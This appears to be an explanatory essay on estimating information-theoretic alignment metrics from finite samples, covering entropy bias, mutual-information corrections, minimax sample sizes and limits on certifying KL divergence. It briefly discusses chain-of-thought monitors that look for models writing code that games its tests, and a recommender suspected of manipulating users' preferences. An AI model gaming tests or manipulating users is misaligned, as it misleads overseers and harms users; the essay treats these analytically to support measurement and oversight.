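# Can information-theoretic alignment metrics be estimated from finite samples?

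## Entropy, mutual information and the problem of estimating them

Information-theoretic alignment metrics use entropies, mutual informations and divergences between probability distributions to describe how an AI system behaves, or how well its objective captures what people want. Alignment here means the fit between what a system does and what its designers or users intend. Each metric is a function of probabilities that are unknown in practice, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a finite sample of a model's texts or recorded actions. The accuracy of these estimates varies a good deal from metric to metric.

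*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) developed a general theory of sending messages that covered both channel noise and how far a message's statistical structure allows it to be compressed. Machine learning later adopted the theory's measures of uncertainty (entropy) and dependence (mutual information), and alignment research adopted them from machine learning.

### The definitions, with one table worked through

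The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log 1/p. Scarlett's university lecture notes, *CS5275 Lecture 8* (2025), list the properties that single out this function: it is never negative, it is zero for an event that is certain, it grows as events get rarer, it changes smoothly with p, and it adds across independent events. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

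The entropy of a random variable X is its average surprise:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x)

It is zero when X is certain and reaches its maximum, the log of the number of possible values, when all values are equally likely. For a sense of scale, Scarlett notes that 27 characters (the letters and a space) could carry about 4.75 bits each, while real English text carries about 1.34. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the surprise that remains in Y, on average, for someone who already knows X:

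H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log 1/p(y|x)

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use an example small enough to compute by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal chance, and the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Write C for the side the cheese is on and A for the mouse's action. The joint probabilities are:

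| | Mouse goes left | Mouse goes right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cheese on the right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

To someone who cannot see the cheese, left and right are equally likely, so H(A) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. Someone who can see it faces odds of 0.8 to 0.2, and H(A|C) = 0.8 ln(1/0.8) + 0.2 ln(1/0.2) = 0.500 nats, or 0.722 bits. The difference is the mutual information:

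I(C;A) = H(A) − H(A|C) = 0.193 nats = 0.278 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so the mouse's movement reveals as much about the cheese as the cheese does about the movement. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

KL divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log P(x)/Q(x)

The KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the real joint table to the table expected if the variables were independent. For the mouse, the independent table has 0.25 in every cell, and the sum 0.8 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.25) gives 0.193 nats again.

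Cross-entropy is the average surprise of an observer who predicts with Q while outcomes come from P. It equals H(P) + KL(P‖Q). An observer who believes the mouse goes for the cheese nine times in ten has a cross-entropy of 0.545 nats, which is 0.044 more than the true entropy of 0.500. Because the KL term is never negative, any predictor's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, build an estimator on this bound, since one can measure a predictor's average loss without knowing P.

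Conditional mutual information is mutual information with a third variable held fixed and then averaged over:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Alignment metrics mostly need this version, with the prompt as Z. A model's reasoning and answer are both about the question, so across a mixed set of questions they share information even if the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Conditioning can raise or lower the mutual information. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, X and Z are independent fair coin flips and Y records whether they differ. X alone gives no information about Y, but it gives one full bit once Z is known, because X and Z together determine Y.

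### The data processing inequality

Suppose Z depends on X only through Y, a situation written X → Y → Z. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, processing Y cannot add information about X. Knowing Y as well as Z cannot raise the average uncertainty about X, and Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, so H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Y,Z) = H(X|Y). Subtracting both ends from H(X) gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose an assistant reports the mouse's movements and gets the direction wrong one time in five. The report then matches the cheese's location with probability 0.68, and the information falls from 0.193 nats to 0.066.

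Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply the inequality to specification. A designer has a true reward function r\*, which ranks outcomes by how much the designer wants them. The designer sends a message of k bits, such as a compressed set of human choices between outcomes, and the AI system constructs a proxy reward r̂ from it. Because these form the chain r\* → message → r̂, the information between r\* and r̂ cannot exceed the information between r\* and the message, which cannot exceed k. Therefore k ≥ I(r\*; r̂), and a proxy that holds a million bits of information about the designer's wishes needs a message of at least a million bits.

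The inequality applies when researchers simplify data before measuring it. Sorting long answers into five categories, for example, makes probabilities far easier to estimate and cannot increase the true information. An estimate from the sorted data can still be too high, because the inequality covers only the true values.

### Six metrics and the decisions behind them

Drift from a reference model is the KL divergence between a model after some stage of training and the same model before that stage. A developer would use it to decide whether to stop or restrain the training. Uncertainty over answers is the entropy of the answers a model would give to one question. When this entropy is high, someone deploying the model might withhold an answer or pass the question to a person.

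Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can have a second model read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as code that merely games its tests. Whether this monitoring can help depends on how much information the reasoning and the output share. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt improves an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information in nats between the reasoning and the property the monitor looks for, given the prompt. When I is near zero, a small error in estimating it changes this bound a lot, since the bound rules out any gain at I = 0 but allows a gain of 20 percentage points at I = 0.02.

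Empowerment measures an agent's influence on its environment as the mutual information between its action and a later state of the environment, given the present state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) propose it as a measure of capability that needs no list of goals, partly because tests built around chosen goals can miss an agent that pursues other goals. The measure could help people decide which agents need closer supervision.

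MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness as how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best. The mouse's score is 0.19 nats, the same as the mutual information, because the mouse goes left as often as right. The measure is meant to help decide whether to treat a system as an agent with aims. One of their examples is a content recommender suspected of trying to change its users' preferences.

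The last metric is the information between intention and specification, and one formal version is I(r\*; r̂), from Marklund and colleagues. The metric bears on whether an objective is good enough to give to a capable system. Marklund and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards outcomes would need an impractically large amount of this information to be safe. An overestimate could therefore lead people to deploy the kind of system they warn against.

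### What it means to estimate one of these

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its bias is its average error over repeated samples, and its variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. An estimator is consistent if its error approaches zero as the sample grows.

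Suppose an evaluator does not know that the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and estimates the goal-directedness score by putting the observed share of such moves in ten into the formula. Nine moves out of ten give 0.37 nats and seven give 0.08. Over all possible runs of ten moves, the estimate averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the true score is 0.19. With a hundred moves, the bias drops to about 0.005 and the standard deviation to about 0.06, so the estimator is consistent, but an estimate from ten moves is nearly useless.

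MacDermott and colleagues describe an average over recorded trajectories as an unbiased estimate of their score. This is true for a predictor chosen beforehand, but their score uses the best predictor in a family, and choosing it on the same data biases the estimate upwards. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of zero, but its estimated score over ten moves is about 0.05 nats on average. No estimator of entropy from a finite sample is completely free of bias. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, point out that an unbiased estimator from n samples exists only for polynomials in the probabilities of degree at most n, and entropy is not a polynomial. Estimating entropy by simple counting can be severely biased when there are more possible outcomes than samples.

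How much any of this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and four tasks are worth keeping apart.

The easiest task is detecting that mutual information is not zero. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) study a test that must distinguish independence from a mutual information of at least ε, and may give either answer in between. For two variables with d possible values each, they prove that about d/ε samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. With a thousand values each and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of ten thousand samples for a joint table of a million cells. For small tables, *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) shows that even the crude method of computing mutual information from observed frequencies and comparing it with a threshold succeeds with about (1/ε) log(1/ε)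 samples.

Ranking two systems requires more of an estimator than detection does, since detection only ranks a system against one with no information. A biased estimator can still rank the two correctly if its bias is about the same for both. Song and colleagues' estimates of empowerment in small text games had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, although their method does not guarantee that an estimate from a finite sample has the right magnitude. But if one model writes longer or more varied text than the other, the two biases may well differ, and the ranking can then reflect style.

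A decision that uses a threshold in nats, such as a limit on drift, requires an estimate of the quantity's size. Wu and Yang show that estimating the entropy of a variable with k possible values to within ε takes on the order of log²k/ε² or k/(ε log k) samples, whichever is larger. If we ignore constants and logarithms, detecting 0.01 nats of mutual information in a small table takes hundreds of samples, while measuring an entropy to within 0.01 nats takes tens of thousands because of the ε² term.

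Certifying the size of a quantity means stating a bound on it with a given confidence, for instance that the information is at least 5 nats with 99% confidence. An estimator can be close to the truth even when no one can prove it from the data. McAllester and Stratos prove that a lower bound computed from N samples and valid for every distribution cannot exceed roughly ln N. Certifying that a model has not drifted far requires an upper bound on the drift, while certifying that its reasoning is informative requires a lower bound on the information.

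### Three kinds of access

The same metric can be infeasible or routine to estimate, depending on what the evaluator can observe. An evaluator who has only samples, for example because the model's interface returns only text, must infer every probability from those samples. Long texts almost never repeat, so their observed frequencies are of little use.

Access to log-probabilities makes estimation easier. An evaluator can estimate drift by sampling texts from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of each text's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. Each ratio is exact, and the average is unbiased. Access helps less when a metric needs a probability that the model does not compute directly. Anwar and colleagues, for example, need the probability of an output given the prompt alone. This is an average over all the reasoning the model might have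 written, and they approximate it with sixteen sampled chains of thought.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) met a related difficulty in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, with an agent that navigates a grid. The model had in effect already chosen its action by the end of its reasoning, so the probability of that action was close to 1 and was a poor guide to the agent's uncertainty. The researchers went back to counting how often the agent took each action over repeated runs.

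Some quantities cannot be sampled repeatedly, such as one person's intention in writing one instruction. If we treat that intention as a fixed fact, its entropy and its mutual information with anything else are zero. Marklund and colleagues get a meaningful number by modelling the true reward as a random variable, with a prior distribution that represents the AI system's uncertainty about it. The result depends on the prior, so two analysts can assign different values to the same person and instruction. Collecting intentions from a thousand people would give real frequencies, but they would describe the variation among those people rather than the uncertainty about what this one person meant.

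## Estimating by counting

An evaluator who has only samples can start by counting them. If a model gives the same answer in 30 runs out of 100, the evaluator estimates that answer's probability as 0.3, does the same for every other answer, and puts these frequencies into the formula for entropy or mutual information. This is called the plug-in estimator, and the mouse's score over ten moves was a plug-in estimate. The method works well when there are few categories and many samples. Otherwise it usually underestimates entropy and overestimates mutual information, and the error is often larger than the quantity the evaluator wants to measure.

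### Why the counted entropy is too low

The plug-in estimate of entropy uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If it is tossed twice, the estimate is zero when the tosses agree and correct when they differ, and each happens half the time. The estimate therefore averages 0.35 nats, with no overestimates to offset the underestimates.

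The same holds for every distribution with more than one possible outcome. Over repeated samples, the observed frequencies P̂ average out to the true probabilities P. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, and by Jensen's inequality the average value of a concave function is never above its value at the average point. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, use this argument to get

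E[H(P̂)] ≤ H(P)

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives the exact size of the gap. Take the cross-entropy of a sample's frequencies under the true probabilities, Σ p̂ log 1/p. Its average over samples is H(P), because each p̂ averages to p. It also equals H(P̂) + KL(P̂‖P), as any cross-entropy does. So

E[H(P̂)] = H(P) − E[KL(P̂‖P)]

The shortfall is the average divergence of the sample's frequencies from the truth. When the sample is large this divergence is close to ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p. Each p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/N, so the sum averages Σ (1 − p)/N, which is (S − 1)/N for S categories of nonzero probability. The leading bias is therefore

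−(S − 1)/(2N) nats

At a given sample size, the bias depends on the number of categories but not on their probabilities. For a multiple-choice question with four options and 100 samples, the bias is 0.015 nats, which an evaluator can usually ignore.

The leading-bias formula stops working when samples are scarce. A sample of N items contains at most N different values, so the plug-in estimate cannot exceed ln N. For example, a variable with 1,000 equally likely values has an entropy of ln 1000 = 6.9 nats. With 100 samples, the estimate cannot exceed ln 100 = 4.6 nats, and it averages 4.54, which is 2.37 nats too low. The leading-bias formula predicts an average shortfall of 5.0 nats. Paninski's bound, which holds at any sample size, is much closer. It limits the average shortfall to at most ln(1 + (S − 1)/N), or 2.40 nats here.

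Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem. The standard deviation of the estimate in this example is only about 0.03 nats, because replacing one sample barely changes the frequencies. Ten evaluators would all get estimates close to 4.54 and might reasonably take their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Paninski warns that, for this reason, standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of the common estimators.

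Small samples can also hide differences between models, which makes rankings unreliable. Suppose a second model spreads its answers evenly over 10,000 values instead of 1,000. Its true entropy is 2.3 nats higher, but with 100 samples from each model the plug-in estimates differ by only about 0.06. Farnia and colleagues found a similar effect in the Vendi score, a measure of variety that applies the entropy formula to a matrix of similarities between samples. On three standard image collections, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the largest number for which they could compute it exactly. Two such scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes, and even then the score of the more varied source tends to be underestimated by more.

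### Mutual information that is not there

Mutual information combines three entropies:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The plug-in estimate of each is too low, but the joint entropy enters with a minus sign and has the most categories. Suppose X has Kx values, Y has Ky, and every combination can occur. Adding up the leading biases gives

[(KxKy − 1) − (Kx − 1) − (Ky − 1)]/(2N) = (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1)/(2N)

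This is positive, so the estimate is too high. For two independent variables with ten values each and 500 samples, the formula gives 81/1000, or about 0.08 nats, when the true value is zero. The estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.013, so an evaluator would almost never see one near zero. An error of this size matters for chain-of-thought monitoring because, under Anwar and colleagues' bound, 0.08 nats would allow a monitor to gain up to 40 percentage points of accuracy from uninformative reasoning.

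One check is to shuffle the Y values among the samples and estimate again. Shuffling destroys any real dependence between X and Y but leaves the counts of each unchanged, so the new estimate shows roughly how much information would appear by chance.

Conditioning on a prompt makes the bias harder to reduce, because the evaluator has a separate table for each prompt, and the bias in each table depends on the number of samples for that prompt alone. With five categories of reasoning, five categories of answer and 100 samples per prompt, the bias is 16/200 = 0.08 nats. Adding prompts reduces the random variation in the average but doesn't change this bias, which falls only with more samples per prompt.

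Paninski points out that the plug-in estimate of mutual information can also be too low, contrary to what others had claimed. The direction of the error depends on how many combinations of X and Y can occur. If Y always equals X, only K of the K² cells are occupied, the mutual information is H(X), and the bias is −(K − 1)/(2N). Even when every cell has some probability, the bias can be negative at fairly large N if most of the probability is concentrated in a few cells. This may well be the case for a model whose answer is almost determined by its reasoning.

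### Corrections, and where they break down

The Miller-Madow correction adds the missing (S − 1)/(2N) back, using the number of different values in the sample in place of the unknown S. This removes most of the bias when N is much larger than S. In the example with 1,000 values and 100 samples, a typical sample contains 90 values that appear once and five that appear twice, so the correction adds 94/200 = 0.47 nats and raises the estimate from 4.54 to 5.01, while the true entropy is 6.91. Using the real S would add 999/200 and give 9.5 nats, more than any variable with 1,000 values can have. Paninski proves that under extreme undersampling the Miller-Madow correction recovers only half a nat, however large the bias. The jackknife, which extrapolates from the estimates obtained by leaving out one sample at a time, recovers one nat.

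Stefano Panzeri and Alessandro Treves worked out the corresponding correction for mutual information, which subtracts the leading bias. This bias depends on how many cells of the joint table have nonzero probability, which the evaluator has to estimate. Counting only the cells seen so far makes the correction too small when the table is undersampled, while assuming that every cell can occur makes it too large when the variables are closely related. In the ten-by-ten table with Y equal to X and 500 samples, the plug-in estimate is 0.009 nats too low, and a correction for the full table would lower it by another 0.081 nats.

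Another approach is to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of singletons, or outcomes that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size N. If one draw is removed at random, its value is absent from the remaining draws only if it was a singleton, so the share of singletons estimates the chance that a new draw would be an unseen value. The typical sample above has 90 singletons among 100 draws, which gives an estimated missing mass of 0.90. The true value is 0.905, since 905 of the 1,000 equally likely values are unseen.

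The Chao-Shen estimator puts this to use in two steps. It first scales down the observed frequencies so that they leave room for the missing mass. In the example each singleton's frequency falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which happens to be exactly right. It then divides each category's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a category of that size would appear in the sample at all:

Ĥ = Σ −p̃ ln p̃ / (1 − (1 − p̃)^N)

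Here p̃ is the scaled frequency and the sum runs over the values seen. A value with probability 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 draws, so each singleton represents about ten values like it. The estimate is 6.87 nats, an error of 0.04, while the plug-in estimator gave 4.54 nats from the same 100 samples.

Small amounts of missing mass can also matter. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (Bastos and Montalvão, 2025) gives an example in which 1,000 draws from a very uneven distribution showed 141 of its 1,000 outcomes. The other 859 had a total probability of under 5%, but they caused most of the plug-in estimator's bias. In the paper's simulations, the Chao-Shen estimator had much smaller errors than Miller-Madow whenever there were fewer samples than outcomes.

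Chao-Shen also has weaknesses, because it relies on repeats and a small sample has few of them. If the 100 draws had contained two repeated values instead of five, the estimate would have been 7.8 nats, and with eight it would have been 6.4. Both counts are quite likely. With no repeats, the estimated missing mass is 1, every scaled frequency is zero, and the formula gives no answer.

Another limitation is that singletons can be used to estimate the total probability of the unseen outcomes, but not how many outcomes share it. A missing mass of 0.1 adds 0.69 nats more to the entropy if it is spread evenly over a million answers than if it is spread over a thousand. Bastos and Montalvão's own method estimates the number of unseen outcomes separately. The classical method predicts how many new outcomes would appear in a further sample, but its variance becomes too large to be useful once that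 sample is larger than the first. Smoothed versions work only for further samples up to about log N times the original sample size.

### How many samples the best method needs

No correction can remove the bias completely. Only polynomials in the probabilities have unbiased estimators, a result that Wu and Yang take from Paninski's article. An estimator assigns a number to every possible sample, and its average is the sum of these numbers weighted by the samples' probabilities. The probability of a particular sequence of N outcomes is a product of N of the probabilities p, so the average is a polynomial of degree at most N. But −p ln p has an infinite slope at p = 0, which no polynomial has, so the two cannot agree for every distribution.

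A polynomial can still approximate −p ln p closely, which leads to better estimators. Paninski showed that the bias of the plug-in estimator is the gap between −p ln p and a particular polynomial, summed over the categories. That polynomial fits worst near zero, where the rare categories lie. Using the best-fitting polynomial instead cuts the worst-case bias from order S/N to order S/N², but its coefficients are so large and vary so much in sign that the variance becomes enormous. Paninski's "best upper bound" estimator uses coefficients chosen to keep a joint bound on bias and variance small.

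Wu and Yang, and independently Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, found a compromise that is provably as good as any, up to a constant factor. They treat common and rare categories differently:

1. For a category that appears more than about ln k times, where k is the number of categories, they use the plug-in term and add 1/(2n), where n is the number of samples. The curve is smooth there and the ordinary correction works.
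2. For a rarer category, they replace −p ln p by the polynomial of degree about ln k that fits it best on the short interval from 0 to about (ln k)/n.
3. They estimate each power of p without bias. For p², for instance, the estimate is the share of pairs of samples in which both members belong to the category.

In Wu and Yang's experiments with 100,000 categories, the polynomial had degree 18, and they used it for categories seen at most 18 times.

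The size of the gain depends on how closely polynomials can approximate −p ln p. On an interval of a given length, the best polynomial of degree L has an error of about the length divided by L². With length (ln k)/n and degree ln k, the error is about 1/(n ln k) per category, against about 1/(2n) for the plug-in estimator. Over k categories, the total bias is of order k/(n ln k) instead of k/n. Jiao and colleagues describe this as an enlargement of the sample, because their estimator with n samples performs about as well as the plug-in estimator with n ln n. Their estimator does not need to know k in advance.

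These minimax results concern the error on the worst distribution with k categories. The plug-in estimator needs on the order of k samples before that error becomes small. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved in 2011 that k/log k samples are necessary and sufficient, and Wu and Yang later determined how the error shrinks beyond that point. Their proof of the lower bound uses pairs of distributions whose probabilities agree in their first several moments (the average, the average square and so on) but whose entropies differ. Samples from the two distributions look almost alike, so no estimator can be accurate for both.

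The joint table for mutual information between two k-valued variables has k² cells. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) prove in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* that the sample size needed grows with the number of cells. The figures below leave out constant factors, so they give only the scale.

| Quantity | Plug-in | Best possible | For k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a k-valued variable | k | k/ln k | 1,000 against 145 |
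| Mutual information of two k-valued variables | k² | k²/ln k | 1,000,000 against 145,000 |

The improvement can be useful in practice. In one of Jiao and colleagues' simulations, a program tried to identify the direct dependencies among seven variables, each with 200 possible values, by linking the pairs with the highest estimated mutual information. With the improved estimator, it found every link once it had somewhat more than 5,000 samples. With the plug-in estimator, it got the maximum possible number of links wrong until it had more than 25,000.

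For small problems the plug-in estimator is good enough. Wu and Yang show that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible once the number of samples n reaches about k²/log²k, where k is the number of categories. With 100 categories, that is around 500 samples.

### Text, bins and clusters

When the outcome is a text, each distinct string is its own category. Wu and Yang mention that about half of the distinct words in Shakespeare's works occur only once, and whole sentences repeat far less often than words. Scarlett gives a rate of 1.34 bits per character for English, so a 100-character passage has an entropy of 134 bits, or 93 nats, but a plug-in estimate from a million samples cannot exceed 13.8 nats. There are around 10⁴⁰ typical passages, and dividing that number by its logarithm still leaves around 10³⁸.

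Plug-in estimates are worse for mutual information. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 pairs of reasoning and answer, and no two reasoning texts and no two answers are identical. The plug-in entropies of the reasoning, the answers and the pairs all equal ln 100, so the estimated mutual information is also ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Shuffling the answers would not change this estimate, because it depends only on the number of samples.

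Estimation is easier for a model that almost always gives one of three short answers, because its distribution is far from the worst case that the minimax figures describe. For longer text, the usual solution is to sort the strings into a few groups by first word, topic or meaning. Semantic entropy, which a later section covers, groups answers that mean the same thing.

Grouping changes the quantity. The entropy of the strings is the entropy of the groups plus the average entropy within a group:

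H(string) = H(group) + H(string | group)

An entropy estimate made from groups leaves out the entropy within each group, which may be what the evaluator wants if differences in wording are irrelevant to the question. Mutual information estimates also miss anything that the grouping ignores. For example, if a model's choice between synonyms carries information about its answer, grouping by meaning discards that information.

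The choice of groups also affects the error. With 500 samples of two independent variables, the bias is about 0.016 nats for a five-by-five table and about 0.36 for a twenty-by-twenty table. If the estimate rises when an evaluator uses finer groups, they may have captured real detail or only added bias. Paninski proves that the estimates converge to the true information if the groups become fine enough to eventually capture all the detail, while the number of cells grows more slowly than the number of samples. If the two grow in proportion, the error never goes away. With as many samples as equally likely cells, the plug-in entropy stays about 0.57 nats too low however large both numbers become, and the Miller-Madow correction reduces the shortfall to 0.26 nats. These theorems assume that the evaluator fixes the groups before looking at the data.

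In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) apply counting to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their aim was to measure how strongly a model's processing of a prompt is related to the words it produces later. In one task, the activations for a single prompt averaged about 590,000 numbers, far too many for direct estimation. They therefore trained neural networks to compress each set of activations into one code from a fixed list of 64 to 1,024 codes, and then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. They trained each network only to reconstruct its own activations, without information about which prompt went with which later state, so the training could not favor codes that made the two look related.

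They tested the method by attaching real activations to pairs of artificial variables whose mutual information they knew. The estimates ranked the cases correctly for every size of code list and came closer to the true curve as the list grew. In the models themselves, when the text followed an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and a later word's code fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten words. When the task was to find a route through a network of points, it stayed high for later steps. For the shorter routes, the prompt's code also had 7.6 times as much information about a second correct route, which the model did not choose, as about a decoy that led nowhere.

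Sampling bias is an unlikely explanation for these contrasts. If two estimates contain the same upward bias, their ratio moves towards one, so the bias would make a decline or difference look smaller rather than create it. The bias is probably small in any case. For 256 prompt codes and 64 codes for later words, it is about 0.08 nats with 100,000 samples and 0.008 with a million, and the researchers had very large samples. They report that the plug-in estimate, usually with a Panzeri-Treves correction, and Paninski's estimator gave essentially the same values. However, the correction in their appendix has the wrong sign. It assumes that the plug-in mutual information is too low and adds a term it should subtract. With a small sample, this would double the bias.

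Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each estimate by the largest one in the same experiment and compare only the ratios, because the absolute values depend on the code list. With 64 codes for a later word, for example, the mutual information cannot exceed ln 64 ≈ 4.2 nats, however much the activations share. The ratios can show that a model's processing of a prompt is more closely related to one later step than to another, but they cannot support a limit stated in nats.

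## What no method can guarantee from samples alone

Counting fails on long texts because they almost never repeat. A neural network can do better by learning which texts are similar, and its estimate may be close to the truth. But an evaluator who has only samples and assumes nothing about their source can prove only a limited amount of mutual information, whatever method they use.

### The ceiling

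McAllester and Stratos consider any rule B that turns N sampled pairs into a number and meets one requirement: whatever distribution the pairs come from, B is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. An evaluator could use such a rule to certify that two variables share at least B nats. They prove that for every such rule, every distribution and every N of at least 50,

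B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 0.96

Even if the true mutual information is a thousand nats, the certified value will almost always stay below this ceiling.

| Samples | Ceiling in nats | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 | 20.5 |
| 10,000 | 23.4 | 33.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.6 | 47.1 |
| 9 × 10¹³ | 69.3 | 100 |

Each additional bit of information to be certified multiplies the necessary sample size by √2, so ten more bits take 32 times as many samples. Marklund and colleagues give an example of a proxy reward with a million bits of information about the designer's wishes. Certifying that amount from samples alone would take an infeasible number of samples, one with about 150,000 digits. The ceiling does not affect a monitor that looks for a yes-or-no property, because the information about such a property is at most one bit (ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats).

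The theorem also covers neural estimators. InfoNCE's formula caps its estimate at log K, and *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2020) shows that the variance of other neural estimators can grow exponentially with the true information. In 2018, Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem that their neural estimator, MINE, needs only a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, and the corrected sample size grows exponentially with the range of scores the network can give.

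### The proof for KL divergence

Suppose an evaluator wants to prove that a trained model P is far from its reference model Q, meaning that KL(P‖Q) is large. They can compute every probability under P but can only draw samples from Q. McAllester and Stratos show that a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ still cannot exceed ln N, except with probability 4δ. The proof compares Q with a slightly altered model:

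1. Let Q̃ be a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N.
2. Every outcome's probability under Q̃ is at least 1/N times its probability under P. The ratio P(x)/Q̃(x) is therefore at most N, and KL(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N.
3. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, all N draws from Q̃ come from Q. This probability is at least 1/4, and in that case the sample is distributed exactly like a sample from Q.
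4. The bound has to be valid for Q̃ too, so it exceeds ln N on at most a share δ of the samples from Q̃. Even if all of these errors fall on samples that came entirely from Q, they make up at most δ/(1/4) = 4δ of them. On real samples from Q, the bound therefore exceeds ln N with probability at most 4δ.

With 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the ceiling holds with probability 0.96.

An evaluator can get close to this ceiling in a simple case. Suppose the trained model always writes the same sentence, and that sentence is absent from 1,000 samples of the reference model. The true divergence is ln(1/q), where q is the sentence's probability under the reference model. From the sample, the evaluator can conclude with 99% confidence only that q is below 0.0046. This gives a lower bound of 5.4 nats on the divergence, compared with the ceiling of ln 1000 = 6.9 nats. If q is 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence is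 115 nats, but the sample would look the same.

Certifying that drift is small is even harder, because samples alone cannot give a finite upper bound on KL divergence that is valid for every pair of models. The trained model might, once in a billion runs, write a text that the reference model would never write. This makes the divergence infinite, but an ordinary sample would almost never contain that text.

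### The proof for entropy

McAllester and Stratos use entropy to show the limits of certifying mutual information from samples. The mutual information of two discrete variables is never more than the entropy of either one, so a proof that mutual information is at least 50 nats is also a proof that each entropy is at least 50 nats. They therefore only need to show that samples cannot certify a large entropy.

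An evaluator who counts a million different texts cannot certify that their source has more than 40 bits of entropy. The source could be a program that picks a random 40-bit number and expands it into a long, random-looking text. Because the number determines the text, the output has at most 40 bits of entropy. There are about 1.1 × 10¹² possible texts, so a million runs have a 63% chance of producing no repeats.

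The proof builds a similar low-entropy imitation of any distribution:

1. Sort the outcomes from most to least probable and keep the first kN² as they are, where k is a constant to be chosen later.
2. Spread the total probability of all the remaining outcomes evenly over the next kN² outcomes. The new distribution has 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
3. In both distributions, each outcome in this flattened tail has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). There are about N²/2 pairs of draws, so the chance that any tail outcome appears twice is only about 1/(2k).
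4. When no tail outcome repeats, the counts (how many values appeared once, how many twice and so on) have the same distribution under the original and the imitation. A bound computed from the counts must be valid for the imitation, so it rarely exceeds ln(2kN²) on the original either.

The total probability of exceeding ln(2kN²) is at most δ + 1.01/k. With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, that bound is just under 0.04. For the same k, ln(2kN²) is about 2 ln N + 4.2, rounded up to 2 ln N + 5 in the theorem.

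This proof covers bounds that use only the counts, but a similar argument covers bounds that also use the content of the texts. Suppose someone makes a list of N² pairs drawn from the real source and gives the evaluator N random picks from it. The mutual information of the list is at most ln N² = 2 ln N. With probability at least one half, the picks are all different entries, and they are then distributed exactly like a fresh sample from the real source. A bound that is valid for every list exceeds 2 ln N with probability at most δ, so it exceeds 2 ln N on the real source with probability at most 2δ.

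A lower bound on the entropy of text would also prove a limit on how well any predictor, however capable, could predict that text. McAllester and Stratos describe such bounds as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and find it unsurprising that nobody can derive them from samples.

### What an evaluator can still prove

Small amounts of mutual information are within reach. Suppose a language model serves as a critic that reads a reasoning text and an answer and judges whether they came from the same run. It accepts 90% of 1,000 true pairs and 15% of 1,000 separately drawn mismatched pairs. By a version of the data processing inequality, the mutual information is at least the KL divergence between the two acceptance rates:

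0.9 ln(0.9/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.85) = 1.40 nats

After allowing for sampling error in both rates, the evaluator can certify with 99% confidence that the true value is at least 0.97 nats, though it may be far higher. This requires no assumption about the texts, as long as the evaluator fixes the critic before drawing the pairs.

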